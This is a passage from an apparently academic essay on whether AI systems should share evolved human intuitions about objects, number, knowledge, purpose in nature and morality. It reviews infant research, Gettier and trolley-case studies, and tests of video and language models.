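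Moore and Lewkowicz (2024) raise a more basic objection to Spelke's view, which is that calling core knowledge a product of evolution doesn't explain how it develops in an individual. Spelke replies that they would treat every kind of stimulation as potentially crucial until someone ruled it out. She says no experiment could meet that standard, because a beating heart is a source of stimulation and an animal can't live without one. This is a fair reply to their standard of proof, but it doesn't explain how core knowledge develops. In her précis, Spelke notes that before a mouse opens its eyes, activity in its retinas resembles the patterns it will later see as it moves. She guesses that similar activity before birth might simulate the movements of solid objects.

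Brian Scholl, who studies adult vision, thinks the simplest explanation is that core systems are perceptual systems. Spelke answers that navigation depends on remembering places that are out of sight, which is hard to count as perception. But Scholl may well be right about objects. If so, the expectation that things persist would be like the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal even to someone who knows they are equal.

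Other commentators, Rongzhi Liu and Fei Xu, argue that people can revise core knowledge, because preschoolers' answers to questions about objects and agents sometimes conflict with what infants expect. Spelke thinks the core systems stay the same while children form different beliefs on top of them. This makes the theory hard to refute from what people say, because core knowledge can explain why adults agree with infants and later beliefs can explain why they disagree. Brain imaging provides a partly independent test. Professional mathematicians thinking about advanced problems use some of the same brain regions that children use to compare groups of dots.

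Margolis and Laurence (2024) argue in *Concepts, Core Knowledge, and the Rationalism-Empiricism Debate* that six systems are too few. Among other things, they would add an innate ability to represent what is possible. Spelke accepts that this ability may be innate but thinks it builds on the system for places. When a rat finds its usual path blocked, it pauses, and the brain cells that mark locations fire in the order of one alternative route and then another before the rat chooses.

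### From three dolls to exact number

None of the core systems can represent exactly seven things. The object system stops at about three, the sense of quantity is too rough to distinguish seven from eight reliably, and infants seem unable to use both systems at once. In *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), Carey explains how children get further:

1. At about two, children learn to recite "one, two, three, four" without knowing what the words mean, much as they might learn a nursery rhyme.
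2. They learn what "one" means, with help from the difference between singular and plural. A child at this stage who hears a request for one toy hands over one, but for any other number grabs a handful.
3. They learn "two", then "three" and sometimes "four", often with months in between. They link each word to a mental model of a small set, which the object system can hold.
4. They notice that moving one word along the list goes with adding one thing to the set.
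5. They conclude that this holds for every word on the list. By about four, most can count out seven toys.

The rough sense of quantity plays little part in these steps, and Carey thinks children connect it to the larger number words later. Spelke suspects that language provides the structure that both core systems lack. Some evidence that language matters comes from deaf adults who grew up without a conventional language and communicate with their own gestures. They have the same core systems as everyone else but only a limited grasp of exact numbers.

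Lance Rips, Jennifer Asmuth and Amber Bloomfield objected in 2006 that the last step has the same problem as "grue". The first few number words also fit a system that eventually starts again from the beginning, as the days of the week do. Carey's account doesn't explain what leads children to prefer the list that never repeats. The step may also be less sudden than Carey suggests. In 2012 Kathryn Davidson, Kortney Eng and David Barner found that many children who could count out a set correctly did not yet know that adding one thing to a set of five makes six.

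So children seem to need a list of words taught by other people, as well as whatever they inherit, to grasp even the idea of seven. That fits Heyes's view that much human thinking is learned from others, and it suggests that an AI could learn the idea from people too.

### Where philosophical intuitions might start

Core knowledge could influence philosophy only indirectly, through the beliefs that people form with its help. An intuition is a conscious judgment, but Spelke says that core knowledge is unconscious and that nobody can discover it by introspection. Nobody has traced this influence from infancy to a philosopher's judgment, but some common intuitions match what the core systems represent.

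Many people are inclined to say that a ship is still the same ship after a crew has replaced its planks one at a time until none of the original wood is left. Infants also seem to care more about an object's continuous path than about its features, since they aren't surprised when a duck goes behind a screen and a shoe comes out. People are less sure that a traveler survives when a teleporter destroys the traveler and builds an exact copy elsewhere, with no continuous path between the two. Some metaphysicians think that any two things make up a third, so your left shoe and the Moon together form an object. Most people find this absurd, and it conflicts with the infant system's assumption that an object holds together and moves as a whole.

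Another early intuition is that causes act by contact. Alan Leslie found in the 1980s that infants of about six months respond distinctively when one object hits another and sets it moving. Isaac Newton's theory of gravity seemed to let the Sun pull on the Earth across empty space, but in 1693 he wrote that it was a great absurdity to think matter could do this with nothing in between. Physicists went on using the theory. An AI without this intuition might have accepted the theory more readily, which would have been an advantage if the goal was correct philosophy.

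The sense of number may also encourage the belief that numbers are real. The philosopher Helen De Cruz argued in 2016 that the evidence about evolved number abilities gives some initial support to mathematical realism, the view that numbers exist independently of what anyone thinks. It does seem that animals would gain from keeping track of how many predators there are only if there is a fact about how many there are. But we can state that fact without mentioning numbers:

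∃x ∃y (Lx ∧ Ly ∧ x ≠ y ∧ ∀z (Lz → (z = x ∨ z = y)))

This means that there is a lion x and a different lion y, and that every lion is one or the other, so there are exactly two lions. Natural selection could favor animals that notice this whether or not the number two exists as an abstract object, so I think the support for realism is weak.

The 2013 comment's claim that every evolved mechanism carries a value fits these systems badly. A wall is solid for a hen, a child and a robot, whatever their goals. Because these expectations hold so broadly, it is plausible both that many species share them and that an AI would learn them.

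### Learning physics from video

PLATO, which Luis Piloto and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2022, was one of the first systems used to test this. It learned to predict what happens next in simple simulated videos. The researchers compared its prediction errors on possible and impossible events, a measure they called surprise by analogy with infants. After as little as 28 hours of video, its errors were larger for impossible events. But PLATO represented each scene as a set of separate objects, which its builders had outlined for it, so it didn't have to learn that there were objects, only how they behave. Similar networks that didn't represent objects separately did worse.

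Meta's V-JEPA learns from videos with parts hidden, without being told what an object is. One network turns the visible parts into an abstract internal description, and another predicts the description of the hidden parts. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested V-JEPA on IntPhys, a set of paired videos in which one of each pair is impossible. V-JEPA's prediction error was higher for the impossible video in 98 percent of pairs, while untrained networks were close to the 50 percent expected by chance. V-JEPA did well on whether objects persist and keep their shape, but was near chance on solidity and collisions. Garrido and colleagues concluded that a system doesn't need hardwired core knowledge to understand intuitive physics.

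A harder test soon made that conclusion look premature. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) used 1,416 realistic videos, many with moving cameras. The videos come in sets of four. In one set, for example, a ball rolls down a path with or without a brick in the way, and it either bounces off course or rolls straight on. Each ending is possible in one setting and impossible in the other, so a model can't succeed by favoring one kind of movement. V-JEPA's score fell to 54 percent, and its successor V-JEPA 2 reached 58 percent. The best language model that could process video, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 56 percent. Human adults scored 96 percent.

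These systems are no longer new, but work from 2026 has found similar weaknesses. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) trained classifiers to judge IntPhys 2 videos from the internal states of several video models, and the classifiers were right only 55 to 68 percent of the time. In *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026), Zhang, Yu and colleagues report that video generators still make objects vanish behind screens or pass through solid barriers. They trained a model on 1.5 million clips about hidden and solid objects, and human judges ranked its videos third among those of 14 models. Training on such clips seems to help, though the ranking doesn't show that the model understands objects as well as an infant does.

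Prediction error has much the same weakness as looking time. In a small study, *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) showed V-JEPA 2 a ball falling toward either a solid platform or a hole. The model's error was higher when the ball stopped than when it kept falling, even when the ball fell through the platform. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, found a related problem in a version of V-JEPA trained on children's head-camera videos. For each of 150 pairs of possible and impossible videos, they compared the model's error across the whole picture with its error at the place where the violation occurred. The two measures disagreed on 43 pairs. In 19 of these, the error across the whole picture was higher for the impossible video, but the error at the violation was higher for the possible one.

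A poor score can also be misleading, since the whole-picture measure missed 24 violations that the local measure detected. Similarly, infants' looks at one part of a scene can reveal an expectation that isn't apparent from their total looking time.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, tested 230 image-processing language models on 12 basic concepts from developmental psychology. The models did worse on basic abilities than on more advanced ones, and larger models did little or no better than smaller ones on the basic abilities. Newer models may well do better, but the result shows that an AI doesn't have to acquire abilities in the order that children do.

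### How much experience an infant needs

A five-month-old who has been awake ten hours a day has had about 1,500 hours of experience. The table compares this with what several AI systems received.

| Learner | Hours of different visual experience | At ten hours a day | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLATO | 28 | 3 days | Higher error for impossible events in simple scenes |
| V-JEPA, smallest training set | 128 | 13 days | Over 70% on IntPhys |
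| V-JEPA, videos from three children | 472 | 47 days | 50% on IntPhys 2 |
| ZWM, videos from 34 children | 868 | 87 days | Near 100% on most parts of a test without hidden objects |
| Five-month-old infant | About 1,500 | 150 days | Looks longer at impossible events |
| V-JEPA 2 | 1.73 million | About 470 years | 52% to 58% on IntPhys 2 |

The results aren't directly comparable, because the tests differ widely in difficulty. The hours of video can also mislead, because the V-JEPA model with 128 hours went through that footage about 2,000 times, the equivalent of 30 years of video.

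In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained a V-JEPA model on videos from three children. It did about as well on the IntPhys 2 test as V-JEPA 2, which was trained on thousands of times as much video, but both scored close to chance. Su and colleagues suspect that children also learn by moving, which these models cannot do. Infants can also hear and touch things. *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (2026) begins to address part of this gap with a test that uses pairs of videos a model can tell apart only by using both sight and sound.

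*Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging result for a general learner. Its model, ZWM, is given one frame of a video and about a tenth of a later frame, and learns to predict the rest of the later frame. It learned to estimate depth, pick out objects and predict what happens when a hand pushes them. A version trained on 132 hours of video from a single child did about as well as the main model on most tasks. But ZWM processes only two frames at a time, so Aw and colleagues couldn't test whether it predicts that hidden objects persist.

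V-JEPA 2's method did much worse than ZWM on the physics test when trained on the same children's videos, so the design of the learner matters a great deal. Aw and colleagues use "architectural nativism" for their position that the learning method and the ways of extracting answers from the model are built in, while its knowledge of the world comes from experience. This is close to Woodward and Cowie's suggestion that learning needs some innate constraint but not necessarily innate knowledge. However, the chicks still expected objects to persist after seeing thousands of examples to the contrary, which counts against applying this otherwise plausible account to human infants.

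An AI may not need to learn about objects and number from video to do philosophy. *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like A Child* (2025) notes that core knowledge appears too early for children to have learned it through language. But a language model, which starts mostly from text, can explain why hidden objects persist or argue about whether a ship is still the same ship after its planks are replaced, even if it sometimes fails to notice in a video that a ball has passed through a wall. AI systems have also proved major theorems about numbers without going through the steps Carey describes. The harder test is a case that people have written little about, such as a new variation on the teleporter. An AI that learned our beliefs about objects from text might not extend them to such a case as we would.

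## Judgments about knowledge and about purpose in nature

Infants' expectations about objects could shape philosophy only indirectly. De Cruz (2015), in *Where Philosophical Intuitions Come From*, proposes a more direct link between everyday thinking and philosophers' judgments about imagined cases. One of her examples comes from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey. Many philosophers have thought that people should assert only what they know. Lackey imagined a teacher who believes on faith that God created the Earth recently, but who recognizes the evidence for evolution and tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The teacher doesn't know this, because she doesn't believe it, yet it seems fine for her to say it, which would mean the theory is wrong.

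De Cruz thinks philosophical intuitions have two sources, and uses a distinction from the philosopher Robert McCauley to describe them. Some skills, such as speaking and working out what other people want, develop in nearly every child without special teaching. Others, such as reading music, become quick and effortless only after long practice. Both kinds produce intuitions. A native speaker notices at once that a sentence is ungrammatical, and an experienced mathematician may sense that a theorem is provable.

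On this account, reactions to imagined cases come mostly from everyday thinking. With training, a scholar of David Hume may develop a good sense of how Hume would have answered an objection he never heard. Philosophers also become skilled at inventing cases that bring out everyday intuitions. Avicenna (d. 1037), for example, asked readers to imagine a man created in mid-air who can sense neither the world nor his own body. He expected them to agree that the man would still be aware of himself, and concluded that the self isn't physical. De Cruz thinks the case works because people already tend to think of minds and bodies as separate.

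An AI could learn much of the trained part from books, so the claim about evolved mechanisms depends on the everyday part. One of De Cruz's two main examples of that part supports the claim, and the other counts against it.

### The man with ten coins

A traditional definition of knowledge is justified true belief. A person knows something if it is true, they believe it, and they have good reasons for believing it.

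*Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) gives two counterexamples to the view that knowledge is justified true belief. In one, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact, Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, though he knows neither fact. His belief is true and he has good reasons for it, but those reasons are about Jones, and the belief is true because of facts about Smith himself. Most philosophers who read this agreed that Smith's belief isn't knowledge.

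The reaction is much older than Gettier's paper. Boyd and Nagel (2013), in *The Reliability of Epistemic Intuitions*, describe a case from the 14th-century philosopher Peter of Mantua. You see Plato run past, mistake him for Socrates, and conclude that Socrates is running. Socrates happens to be running at that moment in a distant city. Peter expected his readers to feel that you don't know Socrates is running.

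Since 1963, philosophers have proposed dozens of extra conditions to repair the definition, but none has won wide acceptance. People can evidently tell that Smith lacks knowledge without a rule that explains why, so some other process must produce the judgment.

### Reading minds

Nagel (2011), in *Intuitions and Experiments*, argues that intuitive judgments about knowledge come from the ordinary ability to work out what other people know, believe and want, which psychologists call mindreading or theory of mind. People use this ability constantly, as reflected in the fact that "know" and "think" are the eighth and twelfth most common verbs in English. Unless there is a special reason to think we judge characters in philosophy papers differently from how we judge real people, we should expect to use the same ability for both.

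Nagel thinks this is good news for philosophers, because mindreading is fairly reliable. People use it to predict what others will do and say, and they can learn from the predictions that fail. Boyd and Nagel add evolutionary reasons to expect accuracy. An animal competes better for food if it can tell whether a rival knows where the food is. People also get much of their information from one another, so they gain by distinguishing those who know from those who don't.

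This supports the 2013 comment's third premise better than any of the research on objects and number. It describes an ability that probably evolved for dealing with other people and that now supplies evidence for theories of knowledge. If everyone shares the ability, people from different cultures should mostly agree about Gettier's cases.

In 2001 Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich reported that students from different cultural backgrounds disagreed about whether a character in a story had knowledge. They told American students about Bob, whose friend Jill has driven a Buick for years, so Bob thinks she drives an American car. He hasn't heard that someone stole the Buick and that Jill replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. Among students who described themselves as Western, 74 percent answered that Bob only believes Jill drives an American car, compared with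 43 percent of East Asian students and 39 percent of South Asian students. If the verdict depends on where someone's family comes from, it is hard to see why philosophers should treat it as evidence about knowledge.

The result rested on only 23 East Asian students, and others could not reproduce it. In *No Cross-Cultural Differences in Gettier Car Case Intuition*, Kim and Yuan gave the same story to students at Yale, including 82 East Asian and 58 white students. 85.4 percent of the East Asian students and 86.2 percent of the white students denied that Bob knew. East Asian students whose first language wasn't English gave almost the same answers as those who had grown up speaking it, which makes it less likely that the two groups agreed because East Asian students at Yale had absorbed Western ways of thinking. Two earlier attempts to reproduce the original result had also failed.

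### The same story in 17 languages

Stich disputed the case for shared intuitions in a reply to Nagel, but later helped collect some of the best evidence that intuitions are shared. For *Gettier Across Cultures*, Machery, Stich and colleagues (2015) tested people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States in their own languages. In one story, Paul's wife Mary hasn't come home. Paul calls a hospital, learns that it has admitted a Mary Jones after a car crash, and rushes out. That patient is a different Mary Jones, but his wife has had a heart attack and is in another hospital. Participants were asked whether Paul knows that his wife is in a hospital.

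The answers depended on the wording. When the choice was between "knows" and "doesn't know", most Bengali speakers chose "knows". When the choice was between Paul knowing and Paul feeling that he knows but not actually knowing, most people in all four countries said he didn't know. Machery and colleagues suggest that the usual Bengali word for "know" also covers some of what English speakers mean by "believe". The second wording could have nudged people toward denying knowledge. But with the same wording, people were far more willing to attribute knowledge in an ordinary case, so the wording can't explain the whole result.

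In *The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia*, Machery, Stich and colleagues then tested the hospital story at 24 sites in 23 countries and 17 languages. At every site but one, roughly 70 to 90 percent of participants denied that Paul knew when given the second wording. The exception was a group of about 20 Bedouins in Israel, too small to show much. With the plain wording, participants no longer agreed, and in a few places, including France and Italy, most said Paul did know.

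People who were good at resisting tempting wrong answers were more likely to agree with philosophers that Paul didn't know. In one of the three puzzles used to test this, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. The answer is five cents, but ten comes to mind first. The odds of denying that Paul knew were two to three times as high among people who solved all three puzzles as among those who solved none. This suggests that the philosophers' verdict isn't a mistake that disappears with thought, although careful readers may just follow a complicated story better.

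Agreement is weaker for other stories. In *Registered Replication Report*, Hall, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) tested 4,724 people in 19 regions with stories about a real thing surrounded by lookalikes. Darrel, for example, correctly identifies a rare squirrel, but every other animal nearby is from an almost identical-looking species. The table shows how many people said the character knew.

| Main character | No lookalikes around | Right, but surrounded by lookalikes | Mistook a lookalike for the real thing |
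|---|---|---|---|
| Darrel | 71% | 60% | 23% |
| Gerald | 63% | 50% | 20% |
| Emma | 35% | 18% | 10% |

Across the stories, 57 percent of participants attributed knowledge in the ordinary version and 43 percent in the version where the character was right by luck. (The paper's figure of "1.86 times more likely" seems to be an odds ratio.) Luck therefore counts against knowledge for many people, but the choice of story mattered more. People were more willing to credit Darrel with knowledge when he was lucky than Emma when she wasn't.

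Machery and colleagues suggested in their four-country study that Gettier intuitions may reflect an innate and universal "core folk epistemology". Universality is now fairly well supported for at least one Gettier story, but being universal would not make the intuitions innate. People everywhere meet others who are right by luck and later regret relying on them, so they could all have learned to distinguish knowing something from being right by luck.

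### What toddlers know about other minds

Evidence that mindreading appears very early would make the innate view more plausible. In the standard test, a child sees a character put a toy in one place and leave. Someone then moves the toy, and the child has to say where the character will look for it. Most children start to answer correctly at around four. Younger children usually point to where the toy really is.

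Very young children seemed to do better on false-belief tests that didn't ask them questions. In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that 15-month-olds looked longer when a woman with a false belief about a toy's location reached for its real location, as if they had expected her to act on her belief. In 2007 Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra showed two-year-olds a film in which a woman wrongly believed that a ball was in a certain box. Seventeen of 20 children looked first toward where she would reach if she acted on that belief.

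This research has not held up well. In 2021, Dora Kampis and colleagues, including Southgate and Csibra, repeated the film study with 160 toddlers in two laboratories. Only about half looked toward the right place, even in scenes where they could have predicted the woman's action without considering her beliefs. The film apparently doesn't get toddlers to predict actions reliably, so it can't show whether they understand false beliefs. De Cruz relied on another study, from 2010, as evidence that seven-month-olds are sensitive to others' beliefs. That study also reported a similar effect in adults, but in 2015 Jonathan Phillips and colleagues traced the adult effect to the timing of a button press used to check attention. The babies had no button to press, but the adult result had been part of the evidence for an automatic ability that lasts from infancy.

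There is better evidence that mindreading depends partly on conversation. Deaf children with hearing parents often learn sign language late, and they tend to pass the false-belief test years later than deaf children whose parents sign. In 2008 David Liu and colleagues combined results from China and North America and found that the average age at which children passed the test differed between places by two years or more. Children may well inherit a tendency to pay attention to what others see and want, but they seem to need a lot of talk about people to make full use of it. If so, an AI trained on what people write about one another would have access to some of the same material.

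### Erring on the safe side

De Cruz questions Nagel's inference that judgments about knowledge are accurate because they are useful. When we judge whether someone knows something, we can mistakenly trust a person who doesn't know or ignore a person who does. One of these mistakes may do more harm than the other. Natural selection would favor whichever tendency does the least harm overall, even if it leads to more mistakes.

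A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Let p be the chance that an informant is right, M the cost of being misled, and L the cost of missing good information. Trusting the informant has an expected cost of (1 − p)M, and ignoring them has an expected cost of pL. So it is better to trust them only if

p > M / (M + L).

If being misled is nine times as harmful as missing good information, people should trust only informants who are more than 90 percent likely to be right. They would then treat someone who is right 85 percent of the time as ignorant. If missing good information is nine times as harmful as being misled, they should trust anyone who is more than 10 percent likely to be right.

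Children are closer to the second situation, because their parents usually know more than they do and mean them well. As De Cruz would expect, three-year-olds tend to believe even an adult who has misled them before. She also points to a 2014 report that older adults were less willing than younger ones to attribute knowledge in a lookalike case, but two attempts to reproduce the result failed. All the participants were adults, so childhood trust wouldn't have explained the difference anyway. De Cruz concedes that nobody yet knows how much the difference in harm between mistakes affects verdicts about philosophical cases.

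The objection shows that the mechanism could have served our ancestors well and still set the wrong standard for knowledge. But this assumes that there is a correct standard. The philosopher Edward Craig argued in 1990 that people have a concept of knowledge in order to pick out good informants. If Craig is right, a cautious standard may be part of what "knowledge" means. An AI with a different standard would then be using a slightly different concept, and wouldn't necessarily be judging knowledge more accurately than we do.

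### Language models on belief and knowledge

Language models can pass many false-belief tests. Michal Kosinski reported in 2024 that GPT-4 solved 75 percent of a set of newly written false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. A task counted as solved only if the model also correctly answered several control versions, such as one in which the character's belief was true.

The main worry is that models recognize a familiar kind of story and supply its usual ending. In 2023 Tomer Ullman altered a standard story in which a character who has never seen inside a bag of popcorn reads its label, which says "chocolate." He made the bag transparent, so the character could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered that the character would believe it was full of chocolate. In 2025 Melanie Sclar and colleagues presented ExploreToM, a program that searches for stories that would be difficult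 for models. GPT-4o was right only 9 percent of the time on some of the resulting sets. Because the program looked for weaknesses, this figure measures how badly a model can do rather than its usual performance.

Language models have also had trouble distinguishing knowledge from belief. In 2025, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues published a test of 24 models. In some questions, a user says they believe something and then asks whether they believe it. The correct answer is yes, even if the belief is false. GPT-4o got 98 percent of these questions right when the belief was true but 64 percent when it was false, and DeepSeek's R1 fell from over 90 percent to 14 percent. Newer models in the study did much better when the false belief was someone else's, answering about 95 percent correctly.

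That contrast suggests that the models could represent a false belief, and that their errors came more from a tendency to correct the user than from a lack of ability. Companies have since replaced these models with more capable ones, so the scores are weak evidence about the best current systems.

In 2025, Nikhil Prakash and colleagues looked inside Llama-3-70B-Instruct to see how it tracked beliefs. They used short stories in which two characters each change something, sometimes without the other seeing. The model had learned to link each character with an object and its state, and to retrieve that link when needed to answer a question. If a story mentioned that one character could see the other, the model used this to update its representation of the first character's beliefs. At least for simple stories, then, the model does more than match a familiar ending. The finding also shows that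 training on text can produce something like a specialized mechanism for tracking beliefs without evolution.

Gettier's own cases are a poor test for a language model because its training text probably includes his paper and many discussions of it, so it could answer correctly by repeating what philosophers have written. New stories in matched versions would be more informative. Nagel describes a set used with students in which Wanda reads the time from a station clock. In different versions, the clock is working, has stopped but happens to show the right time, or has stopped and shows the wrong time. In a fourth, the clock is working, but Wanda looks too briefly to have noticed if it had stopped. A model that judges knowledge as people do should respond to these changes as they do. It should also attribute knowledge to some characters more readily than to others, as people did with Darrel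 and Emma, rather than follow the textbooks and deny knowledge whenever luck is involved.

### Rocks for scratching

De Cruz's other example is the tendency to see purposes in nature. The psychologist Deborah Kelemen asked children whether some rocks are pointy because bits of stuff piled up over a long time or so that animals could scratch on them when they got itchy. Young children consistently preferred the explanation about scratching. They also come up with purposes of their own, for instance that lions exist to go in the zoo.

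Older children and adults choose the physical explanation for the rocks, but they seem to retain the earlier way of thinking. In a 2009 study by Kelemen and Evelyn Rosset, adults accepted more false explanations about purpose when they had to judge quickly, such as that the Sun gives off heat to nurture life on Earth. In 2013 Kelemen, Joshua Rottman and Rebecca Seston found the same effect in physical scientists at leading American universities, who were more likely when rushed to accept that mosses form around rocks to stop soil erosion. Their accuracy on other kinds of statement stayed high, so they weren't just guessing. The scientists accepted fewer false purposes than the general public, but so did people with doctorates in the humanities. This last result, which De Cruz says surprised Kelemen and her colleagues, suggests that scientific training isn't the only kind that helps.

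Findings from two other groups suggest that people suppress the tendency to explain nature by purpose without losing it. Among Romani adults in Romania, those who had been to school gave fewer such explanations than those who had not. People with Alzheimer's disease accept more of them than healthy people of the same age, probably because they can no longer recall the physical explanations they once learned.

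Some of these answers can be read more charitably. In 2013 bethany ojalehto, Sandra Waxman and Douglas Medin argued that people who accept such statements may be thinking about how living things and their surroundings depend on one another. Moss does help hold soil in place, and someone in a hurry may agree with that part of the sentence without believing that this is why moss exists. It is harder to explain the children's answers about pointy rocks this way.

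Explaining things by their purpose is also legitimate in biology. Hearts are for pumping blood, in the sense that natural selection kept them because they pumped blood. The experimenters chose explanations they already knew to be false, so De Cruz warns against concluding that every intuition about purpose is mistaken. The results do show that people extend a useful way of thinking about tools and animals to things such as rocks and the Sun, where it doesn't apply.

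### From purpose to a designer

Philosophers have built a famous argument on this tendency. In the eighth century, the Hindu philosopher Śaṅkara observed that houses, couches and pleasure gardens come from intelligent craftsmen, and argued that a world so well suited to its inhabitants must also have an intelligent source. William Paley compared living things to watches in 1802. De Cruz and De Smedt (2017), in *Intuitions and Arguments*, set out the argument as a comparison of two explanations for an observation:

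- The observation is that the world has features such as complexity and an apparent purpose.
- One explanation is that an intelligent designer made it.
- The other is that it came about by mindless chance.

The observation seems much more likely if there was a designer. Everyday intuition makes both parts of the argument easier to accept, since it makes nature look purposeful and makes order look like somebody's work. Preschoolers think that the wind or a person could mess up a room but only a person could tidy it. Infants look longer when a mechanical claw turns a jumble of blocks into a neat stack than when a human hand does.

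De Cruz and De Smedt don't think this makes people natural creationists. Children and adults tend to call a strip of cloth with evenly spaced holes a belt if they hear that someone cut the holes carefully, but not if they hear that a machine made them by accident. People consider an object's history before deciding that someone designed it. So the argument depends on some background belief about where the world came from, as well as the impression of purpose.

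Charles Darwin weakened the design argument about living things by adding a third explanation besides chance and design. Natural selection is mindless, but it isn't chance, because it keeps the variations that work. Given enough time, it makes complex eyes and wings quite likely, so their complexity no longer favors a designer over every other explanation. Darwin was presumably born with the same tendency to see purpose as everyone else. He and other scientists overcame it with evidence and argument, and schools now teach the result to people who would never have worked it out themselves.

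An AI that copied the human mechanism for seeing purpose would start with the child's mistake of thinking that rocks are for scratching, and would need the same correction. Without the mechanism, it could start with the physical explanation, though it would have to learn about the human tendency to see purpose in order to understand why the design argument appeals to so many people. If the aim is correct philosophy, this mechanism, at least, should be left out. It probably has no place in endorsed philosophy either, since most people who learn how rocks form are content to give up the idea that rocks have a purpose.

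### When the origin of an intuition counts in its favor

De Cruz's examples illustrate a wider difficulty, the access problem. We trust our eyes partly because we can explain how light from an object produces an accurate picture of it. It is much less clear how anyone could have access to truths about numbers, knowledge or right and wrong. The philosopher Hartry Field argued that we should be suspicious of any claim to know about a subject if we think nobody could explain, even in principle, why our beliefs about it are reliable.

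Agreement doesn't show that an intuition is correct. Robert Cummins compared intuitions to a telescope. If everyone sees the same thing through it, they may all be seeing the same flaw in the lens. Astronomers can check a telescope by pointing it at something they can also inspect in another way, but philosophers seem to have no similar check for intuitions about fairness. Feeling certain doesn't show that an intuition is correct either. Nagel describes experiments in which Asher Koriat asked people which of two lines was longer. For one pair, about 85 percent chose the wrong line. In general, people were more confident about the pairs on which they agreed, whether or not the majority was right.

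De Cruz suggests checking the process that produces an intuition. For verdicts on Gettier's cases, we would ask whether people are good at judging what others know in ordinary life, and then whether that ability still works in stories as contrived as Gettier's. An intuition's origin supports it only if both answers are yes. Having evolved isn't enough to support an intuition, since the tendency to see purposes in rocks may have evolved too.

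The tendency to see purpose in nature can be shown to be wrong because geologists can find out how a rock became pointy without consulting anyone's sense of purpose. For knowledge, the nearest thing to an independent check is whether mindreading leads to good predictions, and this tests the Gettier verdict only weakly. If asked today, Bob will say that Jill drives an American car whether he knows it or is merely right by luck. But he would probably lose confidence later if he heard about the theft, whereas someone who had seen the Pontiac would not. So people get some feedback on the distinction between knowledge and lucky truth, but much less than on whether someone believes something at all.

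An AI could use the same feedback to learn which informants stay right when circumstances change, and it might come to draw a line close to ours for the reasons that probably led us to draw it. We have no comparable test for the repugnant conclusion, so even if an evolved mechanism were shown to produce people's reaction to it, an AI would need some further argument to decide whether to copy that reaction.

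## Moral judgment: trolley cases, infants and evolved values

The 2013 comment's argument looks strongest in ethics, which is probably the part of philosophy that natural selection shaped, if it shaped any. The mechanisms behind moral judgment may give people some of their aims as well as their inferences, and experience corrects aims less readily than it corrects predictions. Confer and colleagues also made a better case for evolved desires than for evolved reasoning.

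### The switch and the footbridge

Much of the research uses two imagined cases from the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path, killing him. In a 2007 online study by Marc Hauser and colleagues, 85 percent of participants thought it permissible to turn the trolley, but only 12 percent thought it permissible to push the man.

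People find it hard to explain why they answer the two cases differently, just as they reach a verdict on Gettier's cases without being able to state a rule that produces it. Mikhail (2023), a legal scholar, reports a similar split in an early experiment with 40 people. One participant called their reaction "not logically justifiable", and another had gone with a gut response and was curious how to reconcile the two answers.

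### A grammar of battery

Mikhail thinks they follow a rule anyway, much as English speakers follow rules of grammar that they couldn't write down. Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008) draw the same comparison with Chomsky's universal grammar, the principles that would prepare a child to learn whichever language it grows up with. In *Universal moral grammar* (2007), Mikhail proposes that people are born with a similar moral faculty, which would be a module, in the loose sense, for judging actions.

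The theory relies mainly on two legal rules. The first forbids intentional battery. *Any Animal Whatever* (Mikhail, 2013) takes its definition from American law, under which a person commits battery by acting with the intent to cause a harmful or offensive contact with someone else, if a harmful contact results. Consent or a special justification, such as self-defense, can excuse it. The second rule, the principle of double effect, permits harm as a side effect if the act is not wrong in itself, the person intends the good result and not the harm, the good outweighs the harm, and there is no better option.

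To apply these rules, the mind would have to go through several steps, all of them unconscious:

1. It works out from the story what causes what, and in what order.
2. It assumes that the person is trying to bring about the good result, unless something suggests otherwise.
3. It separates the means to that result from the side effects.
4. It checks whether the means include a battery. If they do, the act is wrong. If the harm is only a side effect, the mind checks the other conditions for double effect.

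In the footbridge case, the trolley stops because it hits the man who is pushed, so this harmful contact is a means of saving the five. In the switch case, the five are safe as soon as the trolley leaves the main track, before it hits the man on the side track. His death is therefore a side effect, and saving five outweighs it.

The theory predicts both verdicts but does less well on cases between them. Hauser and colleagues also described a side track that loops back toward the five, so that turning the trolley saves them only because it hits a large man on the loop. This uses the man as a means, as on the footbridge, but 56 percent of participants still thought it permissible to turn the trolley. The figure rose to 72 percent when a heavy object behind the man would have stopped the trolley. The theory predicts the direction of this difference, but most people permitted turning the trolley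 even in the first case, where its rule forbids it.

In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested another intermediate case by asking 1,418 people with graduate degrees to rate actions from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Pushing a man into the path of a runaway boxcar averaged 5.3, dropping him through a trapdoor with a lever averaged 4.5, and turning the boxcar averaged 3.7. The push and the drop both use the man as a means, so Mikhail's two rules treat them alike. About half the gap between pushing and turning therefore seems to come from using bodily force, which the rules leave out.

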